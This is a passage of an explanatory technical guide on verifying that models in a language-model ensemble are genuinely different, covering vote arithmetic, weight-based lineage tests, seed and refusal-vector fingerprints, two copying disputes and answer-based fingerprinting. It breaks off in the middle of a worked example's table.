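# How to verify that the models in a language-model ensemble are genuinely different

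## What "different" has to mean for an ensemble

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. An ensemble puts one question to several such models and combines their answers, most simply by majority vote. Organisations increasingly use these panels to verify facts, review code and screen decisions, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). The members can outvote one another's mistakes only if those mistakes differ. If they all make the same mistakes, the ensemble costs several times as much as one model for little or no gain.

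Developers usually build a model in stages. In pretraining, they start from random weights and train on an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, or post-training, they train the result further on conversations, code or whatever the product needs. A checkpoint is one fixed set of weights produced by this process. Most users send questions to an endpoint, a served route to a model, which might not run the checkpoint it names. Some developers publish their weights, so that anyone can inspect, run or retrain them, and others keep them closed. Testing is white-box if the tester has the weights and black-box if the tester sees only answers.

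Two models are a "related pair" if they descend from the same pretrained weights, which makes them members of one model family, or if one learned from the other by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The original purpose was to get a smaller, cheaper model with much of the teacher's skill, but *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) points out that people can also use distillation to clone a proprietary model without permission.

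To compare models, testers reduce each one to a fingerprint, a measured summary of its weights or its answers. Many answer-based fingerprints rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. For example, "the contract is void" and "the agreement has no legal force" would have similar embeddings even though they share hardly a word. Simpler summaries can also work. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) counts how often a model gives each one-word answer to requests such as "Name a sound".

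### Two senses of "family"

Published work uses "family" loosely. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, defines it as a lineage of checkpoints with shared ancestry but sorts 165 models by product line, under labels such as "gpt", "claude" and "qwen". Bruckner puts Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base, under "other" with models from unrelated vendors. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, groups vision-language models by architectural line. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, used documented training histories to split nine developer families into eleven lineage groups, but one group still contains models built on different bases.

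*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) makes the distinction that matters most, between models of independent origin, models of the same series and models with a shared base. Models in a series have a common architecture and training pipeline but differ in size. Only shared-base models start from the same pretrained weights. From here on, "family" refers only to models with a shared base, and a brand's range of models is a product line. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes in one series, therefore belong to separate families if their developer pretrained each from scratch. They may still be a poor combination for an ensemble, but for reasons other than shared weights.

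### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose an ensemble of five members answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least three members are. The probability that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. For exactly four it is 0.6%, and for all five it is 0.03%. The total is 5.8%, so voting removes more than two thirds of the errors a single member would make. This is the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about voters who are each right more often than not. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as a cancellation of errors and stresses that it depends on the errors being uncorrelated.

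Now suppose three of the five are the same model under different names and always give the same answer. Those three decide every vote, whatever the other two answer, so the error returns to 20%.

A single duplicated pair does less damage, but still a good deal. If two of the five members are the same model, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, exactly as often as with three independent members.

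Dependence can also be partial. Suppose that on 30% of questions all five members copy one draw, and on the rest they answer independently. The error is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.8%, or about 10%. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand members would be wrong 6% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor on the error from a smoother model, in which each member errs when its hidden score falls below a threshold, and the members' scores are correlated. If each member is wrong 20% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the floor is 11.7%. As the correlation approaches 1, the floor rises to the error of a single member.

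A majority vote can even do worse than its average member. Suppose that on a third of all questions, three of the five models are wrong together, and that no model is wrong otherwise. If the trio changes from question to question so that errors are spread evenly, each model is wrong only 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong 33% of the time. According to the textbook, the error of a majority vote can be at most twice the average error of its members. Real ensembles can also do worse than a single member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, and that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

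### Five claims an auditor might certify

"These models are different" can mean at least five things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. The endpoints run different checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints do not share pretrained weights.
3. Neither model learned from the other's outputs, and they have no teacher in common.
4. Their training data differ.
5. Their errors are independent.

The list is best read cumulatively, so that an auditor who certifies one line has also checked the lines above it. Each claim is about a pair of models, and an ensemble of five has ten pairs. The nearest published parallel is *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about models that write, defend and attack software. It splits what two models can share into six dimensions, including data, lineage and vendor, and treats independence as a property of the pair, so the same checker may be independent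 of one model and correlated with another.

**Different checkpoints.** When the weights are public, comparing the files is almost enough to tell whether two checkpoints are different. The exception is a copy stored at lower numerical precision, which has different numbers in its files but behaves almost identically. For a closed endpoint, the evidence has to come from its answers. Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, and found that 92 answered like the model they were advertised as running. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. An ensemble that included both that endpoint and a genuine Gemma 4 would have given one model two votes.

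Closely matching answers are strong evidence that two checkpoints don't differ, but diverging answers are only weak evidence that they do, because the same model can answer differently when a host changes its precision, switches reasoning on or off, or adds hidden instructions. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of endpoints serving the same model through different hosts, and ten of those pairs were as far apart as some pairs of different models.

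Even certainty that two models are different checkpoints would not rule out a shared base model, since any fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint. Two fine-tuned versions of one base have different weights but may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model that handles images and the text model it was developed from chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed.

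**No shared pretrained weights.** White-box tests work best for this claim. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models were trained from independent random weights, and it identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed from 21 open models. Without the weights, an auditor mostly depends on the developer's word. One black-box alternative, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), lets a developer test whether another model is independent of its own, but it requires records of the order of the original model's training documents, which an outside buyer will rarely have.

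The white-box tests remain valid whatever data the two models trained on. This is useful when testing for shared ancestry, but it means a clean result can't tell us whether the models share a teacher or training data. Distillation trains a student on text its teacher generated, so the two models' weights can be entirely unrelated. For example, DeepSeek trained versions of both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on outputs of its R1 model, so these students share a teacher even though they started from different pretrained weights.

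**The models should have no distillation link.** An auditor can compare a suspected student with a list of possible teachers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports correctly identifying the teacher of all seven students, but making no correct identifications once the teacher's reasoning was hidden and only its final answers remained. A negative result also covers only the teachers on the list, so an auditor can conclude little more than that the test found no link to those candidates.

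Two developers can train their models on the same documents without using each other's outputs. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with an emphasis on Korean, states that about 70% of the pretraining corpus comes from collections that Nvidia has released publicly, which any other developer can download. Sharing data and sharing a teacher are also less distinct than the list suggests, because public corpora may contain text that an earlier model wrote, and any model trained on that text learns a little from the earlier one.

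**Different training data.** Training data can differ by degrees, and evidence of how much two models share is thin. Developers' disclosures are the most direct evidence, but they are often incomplete. Ghanem suggests asking developers to disclose how far their corpora overlap, and planting marked text in public sources to see which models pick it up. Models' behaviour also offers hints. Wu and colleagues compared the words that models rank as most likely to come next, and scored the overlap after correcting for shared vocabulary. The average score was 0.35 for pairs with identical training data but separate weights, 0.33 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.17 for pairs with no documented relationship. The first two averages rest on only three pairs each, although models that other organisations had trained on the same corpus also scored well above unrelated ones. If the pattern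 holds, sharing data can make two models look as alike as sharing weights does, and an auditor cannot tell from a similarity score alone which of the two has occurred.

**Independent errors.** Suppose two models share no weights, teacher or documents. They still face the same questions, and some are harder than others. If each model is wrong 5% of the time on the easy half and 35% of the time on the hard half, the average error is 20%, as before. If the models err independently on any given question, both are wrong on 6.25% of questions, where full independence would give 4%. Five such models produce a wrong majority 11.8% of the time, about double the 5.8% calculated earlier, even though no model copied another.

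Eckhardt and Lee, whose work Ghanem builds on, described this mechanism for conventional software. In symbols, if *b*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are the two models' chances of error on question *x*, the chance that both err is

E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

and the covariance is positive whenever the same questions are hard for both. Knight and Leveson later saw the effect in 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification. A negative covariance is possible too: models with opposite strengths would do better than independent ones.

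Only a record of the models' errors on questions like those the ensemble will face can support a claim about their errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models on estimation problems. Strict independence therefore looks unattainable for most ensembles, so a more realistic goal for an auditor is to certify how far a pair of models falls short of it on a stated kind of question.

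The other four claims still matter, mainly because a record of errors covers only the questions someone has asked. Two models with the same base may look fairly independent on a test set but fail together on an unfamiliar problem. Knowing their ancestry gives a reason to expect this, but it doesn't reliably indicate how strongly their errors will be correlated. Bugaud found errors more strongly correlated within families than across them, while the study of estimation problems found no distinguishable difference.

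### What a vendor's name leaves open

Choosing models from different companies, as buyers often do to secure diversity, does not guarantee that the models are different. The Maverick endpoint has already shown that a name need not match the checkpoint behind it, and a company may also sell a model under its own brand that builds on another company's pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, and one of its vice-presidents said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. The additional training may well make the two models less alike,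 but Composer 2 is still derived from Kimi K2.5, so an ensemble of both contains one family twice. Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* reports that the Saudi firm Humain likewise built its Arabic model on the MiniMax-M3 line from China.

A shared brand doesn't show that models belong to one family, either. Kim and colleagues compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X v3, a model from Writer, which sells AI to businesses. The two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Bruckner could not distinguish the answer distribution of Writer's later Palmyra X5 from that of an open Qwen3 model. Parikh notes that Writer itself names GLM-5.2 as the base of the successor, Palmyra x6. If the first two resemblances reflect descent, which nobody has proved,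 the three Palmyra releases belong to three different families.

Models with different names can share a teacher or training data, since the two R1 students carry the names of rival product lines and Nvidia's corpus is open to every vendor. Ghanem concludes that "different vendor" covers the training and alignment procedure but only part of the lineage, and that training data typically overlap across vendors. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the same point about automated validators, arguing that nominal differences do not establish independent reasoning. A name does give a little information about errors. On the leaderboard with the 60% average, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, with accuracy held constant, so nearly all of the agreement remains when the models come from different companies.

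### Identity and kinship

Checking an ensemble requires knowing whether its models are related, but much of the research on fingerprints is about identifying which model wrote a text. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes that task as determining which model generated an output, and lists separately the methods that test whether one model derives from another.

An identity test can correctly report "Composer 2" for one endpoint and "Kimi K2.5" for another and still miss their shared ancestry. To tell related models apart, an identity test has to use small differences in their behavior, while a kinship test needs traits that persist through years of separate training.

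Current methods are much better at identifying a specific model than at telling which models are related. With forty one-word answers, Parikh named the exact model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time, and the right family 96% of the time. Every model tested already had a profile in the reference library, so recognising the model also revealed its family, and the 96% doesn't show that the method can detect kinship. When Bruckner's fingerprint was used to check whether an endpoint ran the model it claimed, it had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which is the rate of both false acceptances and false rejections at the threshold where the two are equally common. Bruckner also tested kinship without relying on a model's own profile, by assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour among the others. Only 59.5% of these assignments were right, against 18.4% by chance. Part of the shortfall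 comes from the catch-all label "other", which no method could predict, but without those models the figure would still be only roughly two thirds, far too low to clear a pair for an ensemble.

Similarity can mislead about lineage in both directions. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron is a documented descendant of Llama, but it measured closer to Qwen models than to any Llama checkpoint. Unrelated models can also look similar, and Parikh cautions that the match between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 does not prove that either derives from the other. Some tests measure something other than lineage. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether endpoints that report the same token count for a prompt belong to the same family. Matching counts indicated a shared system for splitting and wrapping text, and on fresh data the method caught only half of the related pairs it could assess. It could give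 no verdict on half of the data, and the paper requires such cases to be recorded as uninformative, not as evidence that the models differ.

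## Check the declared origins and, where possible, the weights

The easiest evidence to get about a model's origins is what its developer has published. An open model usually comes with a model card (a page that describes the model), a licence, a configuration file listing the number and size of its layers, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments the model reads. An auditor should read all of these before running any test, because if the developer names the parent model, no test is needed to establish shared weights.

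### What the paperwork can show

A model card is most useful when it names the parent checkpoint and explains how the developer changed it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco and the model-fingerprinting company VAIL, accepts three kinds of proof that one model descends from another: official documentation of the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoint itself, or an authoritative outside analysis. A shared architecture, tokenizer or name isn't enough under this standard.

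A model's name can reveal little about its origins. Of the 46 Nvidia Nemotron models in one of the report's two catalogues, 27 start from Qwen weights, nine from Llama weights and ten from Nvidia's own. Some of their names include the parent model's name, but others don't, such as Nemotron-Cascade-8B, which starts from Qwen weights.

The auditor also has to trace each model's origins past its immediate parent. Nvidia states that it made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on outputs of R1. An ensemble of this Nemotron, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model would have three vendors, but the Nemotron could be related to both of the others.

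Declared origins are often incomplete. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry lists Mistral-7B as the base of SOLAR-10.7B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, and notes that Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data. The documentation therefore identifies the model's family but can't support a claim about its data. Chang and colleagues describe disclosure in general as incomplete and uneven. They used Google and Meta models for comparison because nobody has documented Qwen weights in them, but declined to call those models verified as independent. Similarly, a model card that names no parent doesn't show that the model has none.

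Configuration files are only weak evidence of whether two models share weights. The 21 models in *Independence Tests for Language Models* all have the same architecture, yet they come from six separate pretraining runs. Models with different layer sizes can also share weights, as Llama 3.2-3B does with Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta cut down to make it. Tokenizers are weak evidence too, because a developer can borrow one for a new model or replace the one in an inherited model. A licence or copyright notice from another company is a good reason to ask questions, but it may have come with borrowed code rather than borrowed weights.

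If the developer declares a parent model, the auditor may still want to check the claim. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues propose testing whether the changes in a model's weights are consistent with the changes in what it knows. They consider similar architecture insufficient to establish lineage.

### Testing for a common start

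*Independence Tests for Language Models* treats a model's initial weights as random and everything else, including the training data, as fixed. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that two models started from independently drawn weights. A fine-tuned model and its parent trace back to the same initial weights, so the null hypothesis is false for that pair.

We need to know how similar two independent models would look by chance. Ideally, we would retrain the first model many times from new random numbers and compare each rerun with the second model. That is too expensive, but we can use shuffled copies of the first model instead, which takes little compute. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number for later parts of the model to combine. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change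 the model's answers. The random start favours no particular order and ordinary training treats all units alike, so a shuffled copy is exactly as likely to come out of training as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

The test then works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of similarity that compares the two models' weights position by position.
2. Apply it to the original pair.
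3. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random *T* times, and compare each shuffled copy with the second model.
4. Count the copies that are more similar to the second model than the original was, breaking ties at random. If there are *k* of them, the p-value is (1 + *k*) / (*T* + 1).

If the models are independent, the original is no more likely to stand out than any of its shuffled copies, so every possible p-value is equally likely. The p-value is therefore exact, meaning that an auditor who calls a pair related when *p* is at most 0.01 will have a false-positive rate of 1% (if *T* + 1 is a multiple of 100). But if one model descends from the other, the fifth unit in the first still corresponds to the fifth unit in the second. Shuffling destroys that correspondence, so the original should match the other model more closely than any shuffled copy does.

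With 99 copies, *p* can't fall below 0.01, which is weak evidence when an ensemble of five has ten pairs to test. Even if all five models were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be nearly 10%. A faster version of the test avoids this limit. It matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, checks how closely the matching follows the original order, and combines the results across layers. When the researchers compared Llama 2 7B with four of its descendants, the *p*-values were too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). Four independent models with the same architecture gave values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (text fragments), more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

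The exact p-value limits only false alarms, so a vendor could fine-tune someone else's model, shuffle its units and still pass the test. The test also requires the two models to have the same architecture.

A second test in the same paper does not need these assumptions. Many language models have layers with two parallel sets of weights, called the gate and up projections, whose outputs are multiplied unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The test matches the units of the two models twice, once using the gate projections and once using the up projections, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They should agree for related models, even after shuffling, but only by chance for unrelated ones.

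This version doesn't give an exact p-value, although its output behaved like one in practice. Over 141 independent pairs, the scores were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and all 69 related pairs scored practically zero. If a model has layers of another design, the researchers first train a gated substitute to imitate each one. The test can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of the other, which let the researchers identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had kept in Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its gated blocks from scratch. But they can't list every possible disguise, so a determined vendor might still find one that works.

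For a large collection of models, a simpler summary may be enough to decide which pairs to test. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix built from each block of weights, which describe how strongly the block stretches its input in different directions. They then fit a number to how the largest eigenvalues tail off. Shuffling leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so neither affects the fitted number. Llama 3.1 and its fine-tuned descendant Tulu 3 have almost identical signatures, while Llama 2's is clearly different. The method gives a similarity score and not a p-value, so I would use it only for screening. For a handful of models, the stronger test takes only modest compute.

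### Traces of the random seed

Some fingerprints test more directly for a model's random starting weights. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that even an untrained model, given random input, consistently assigns lower probabilities to some next tokens than to others. Which tokens these are depends on the seed, the number that initialises the random-number generator.

To compare two models, the researchers give both the same random inputs and find the outputs that each rates lowest on average. For each output on both lists, they calculate the correlation between the two models' ratings across the inputs. If these correlations are significantly higher than those between columns of noise, the researchers classify the models as related.

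To test SeedPrints, researchers trained small models from four seeds on the same text in the same order. The method linked each trained model to its own starting point and to none of the other seeds they compared it with, so it wasn't just detecting the shared training data. But the surviving signal is weak, with a correlation of only about 0.006 in one experiment. For Code Llama, which Meta trained on 500 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, SeedPrints gave a p-value of 0.002. This is below the method's threshold of 0.01, but it is far weaker evidence than unit matching gives for the same pair.

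Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to recover traces of the weights' initial values from published models. The investigators searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduce those traces. In a search that large, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma, or eight standard deviations above ordinary variation. The strongest matches for the six main models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so commercial-scale training evidently doesn't erase the traces.

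The analysis also found that Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests that it may be K3 with further post-training. A shared seed doesn't prove this, because a developer can reuse a seed for a separate pretraining run. The two models would then share initial weights but not pretrained weights, so they wouldn't belong to the same family. An auditor who finds a shared seed should ask the developer where the two training runs diverged.

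### Refusal vectors

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) base their fingerprint on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model and record its internal state at each layer. For each layer, they subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, then average these directions over most of the layers to get the refusal vector. They compare models by the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

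Among eight independently trained models, every pair scored within 0.031 of zero, but the models could still refuse in similar ways. Independently trained models have no common coordinate system, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a model's internal state, usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The fingerprint probably works because descendants inherit their parent's coordinates. If so, it is another test of shared weights, despite the word "behavioral" in the title, and it needs access to the model's internals.

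Xu and Sheng then tested the method on 76 compressed, fine-tuned or merged models derived from six base families, and it assigned every one to the right family. Harsher changes weaken the signal. Two models from which other developers had stripped the safety training scored only 0.47 and 0.50, and a pruned Llama model, with many of its weights removed, scored about 0.3 against other descendants of the same base. These scores are still well above those of unrelated models, and the paper's suggested cut-off of 0.2 would identify all three as related. But Xu and Sheng haven't tested the method against a vendor who deliberately alters the refusal vector.

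### Two accusations of copying

Anyone can download open weights and calculate a similarity score, but knowing what score to expect from unrelated models is much harder. Two public accusations of copying depended on that expected score.

**Pangu and Qwen.** In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claims that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it converted Qwen from an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model and continued training it.

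As evidence, they measured the spread of the weights by calculating the standard deviation in four attention matrices, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another, at each layer. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changed from layer to layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked documented derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled, and found that their curves stayed close to those of their parent models.

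zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, and ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions a separate allegation from someone claiming to be a former employee.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that it had developed Pangu independently and had not simply continued training another company's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, which could account for the copyright notice (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

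The accusers showed that known derivatives score highly, but they lacked a large set of unrelated models with similar designs and training to show how often such models also score highly. Their own comparison gives some cause for concern, since correlations within the Qwen line reached 0.9, and Alibaba may have pretrained many of those models separately. Tong and colleagues later applied the same measure to small models trained from different random seeds, and three of the four unrelated pairs scored between 0.91 and 0.95. One true descendant, which had been further trained on computer code, scored only 0.49.

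These results don't show that Huawei's model is independent. The small models had only twelve layers, so each curve had twelve points, and the unrelated models had trained on the same original text. On 58 public models, the measure separated derivatives from independent models almost perfectly. A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't conclusive. Unit matching would be far more informative, since it works across architectures and both models' weights are public.

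**Solar Open and GLM.** The second dispute had a clearer outcome. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a national project that required models built from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko relied on a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals passing through each layer.

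Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Upstage held a public verification session the next day and disclosed the model's training record. Asked about a licence notice, Upstage said it had reused openly licensed code to make the model easier to run and had since corrected the attribution, according to Digital Today.

Sionic AI then re-examined its own evidence. LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two unrelated lists both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their cosine similarity will be about 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, even though they have nothing else in common. Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them removes the effect and gives the ordinary correlation. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports both measures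 for Solar and GLM, and adds a known derivative of GLM (INTELLECT-3) and an unrelated model from Microsoft (Phi):

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

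By the original measure, Phi looks more like Solar than GLM does. Shuffling one list would also have exposed the problem, because it barely changes a cosine similarity that comes from the means. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone can't show whether one model derives from another, as they make up less than 0.0002% of a model of this size. The low correlation therefore removes the evidence for copying but doesn't prove independence. The training record is better evidence, and a buyer can ask a vendor for it before any dispute arises.

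### Distillation without shared weights

If every pair in an ensemble passes the unit-matching test, an auditor can be fairly confident that the tested checkpoints don't share initial weights. The auditor needs separate proof that an endpoint runs those checkpoints. The test also doesn't detect distillation through outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* explicitly counts a student as independent of its teacher if the two were randomly initialized separately.

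A weight test reported to detect "distillation" may not identify the teacher model. Tong and colleagues report perfect detection in that category, but their examples include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which they compare with the Qwen model it started from. In that case, the test detected the student's original weights.

The Nemotron study contains a possible example of influence that comparing weights doesn't detect. For each model, Chang and colleagues listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. For Nemotron models built on Nvidia's own weights, comparing weights gave a Qwen share of 11.9%, against the 12.0% expected from the catalogue's make-up. Comparing outputs, using a different catalogue, gave 20.4% against an expected 14.9%. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, which might explain the difference, but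 the researchers couldn't rule out that it came from the catalogues or the methods.

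## Fingerprint closed models from their answers

Vendors don't release the weights of most commercial models, so an auditor has to compare the models' answers instead. The usual approach is to ask every model in the ensemble the same questions, turn the answers into embeddings and measure the distances between models. This requires only ordinary access to the models, but answers are less direct evidence of a model's ancestry than weights are.

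### From answers to distances

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and send the same ones to every model.
2. Fix the settings that affect the answers, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token.
3. Collect several answers from each model to each prompt.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding, using one embedding model throughout, and average each model's embeddings for each prompt.
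5. For each prompt, calculate the mean of all the models' averages and subtract it from each of them.
6. Join each model's results end to end, in the same prompt order, to form one long vector.
7. Calculate the distance between every pair of vectors.

The prompts should leave room for the models' answers to differ. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of eight models had written an answer. It was right for 95% of answers to requests for argument or advice and 88% of creative pieces, but only 36% of rewrites of a supplied passage, where the passage dictates most of the content.

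The subject of the prompts seems to matter less. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*LLM DNA*, 2025) fingerprinted models with 600 questions from public benchmarks and then with 600 strings of random words. The random strings separated related from unrelated models about as well as the questions did. They warn that some closed models may refuse such strings, and that a vendor who knows the prompts could train a model to answer them unusually, so an auditor should keep the prompts private or draw fresh ones for each audit.

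Settings can affect a fingerprint as much as the model does. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found across 41 checkpoints that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more, on average, than switching to another model in the same group. Lowering it to 0.7 changed the fingerprint about as much as switching to a model from a different group. The auditor should therefore use the same temperature, length limit, instructions and reasoning mode for every member. If an endpoint hides or ignores some of these settings, storing reference fingerprints at several settings helps. In a test with 30 known checkpoints, storing eight references for each instead of one raised identification accuracy from 82% to 99%.

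Repeated answers are needed because a single answer is only one of many that the model could have given. Suppose that a model's embeddings for a prompt scatter around their mean with variance *V*, and that the auditor averages *R* answers. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between two models, averaged over prompts, is

true squared distance + *V*₁/*R* + *V*₂/*R*,

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two models' average variances. Two endpoints running the same checkpoint will therefore appear some distance apart, and a model with more varied answers will look further from everything else. Adding prompts doesn't shrink the extra terms, since they are already averages over prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt does, and the auditor can also estimate the variances from the repeated answers and subtract the extra terms. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration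 bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, derive a more general bound on the error, and one part of it likewise shrinks only with repetition.

With a fixed budget of 80 answers per model, Hu and colleagues identified 92% of fingerprints correctly using 80 prompts answered once each, and almost 100% using five prompts answered 16 times each. The test only covered identifying which known checkpoint was answering. Five prompts would give little evidence of whether two models are related, so their main design, with 20 prompts and four answers to each, seems a more sensible starting point.

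The choice of embedding model seems to make little difference. Wu and colleagues got similar results from one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.1 billion.

Subtracting the prompt mean helps because answers to the same question resemble one another whichever model writes them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that the 50 most similar answers to an open-ended question came from about eight of 25 models on average, and treats this as a sign that models are converging. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the earlier study's threshold for convergence. The gap between same-model and different-model similarity is therefore fairly small. In *The Multilingual Artificial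 Hivemind* (2026), the mean cosine similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

Joining the embeddings in a fixed order keeps each answer paired with the other models' answers to the same prompt. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this pairing matters. Their method swaps a few characters in each prompt and compares how two models' answers shift. When they shuffled the shifts so that the two models' shifts no longer corresponded, the method did no better than chance.

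The main options for the last step are cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, and Euclidean distance, which also depends on their lengths. Step 5 doesn't affect Euclidean distances, because subtracting the same mean from two vectors leaves the difference between them unchanged. It does change cosine similarities, and it can help a classifier that has to compare answers to different prompts. Hu and colleagues also tried a distance that compares the whole spread of a model's answers and not just the average. It raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.3%, although it helped more with models that were hard to tell apart.

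### A worked example

Suppose an ensemble has three models, and that the auditor uses two prompts and an embedding with only two numbers. The averages after step 4, and the same averages after subtracting the prompt mean, are:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 1, centred | Prompt 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
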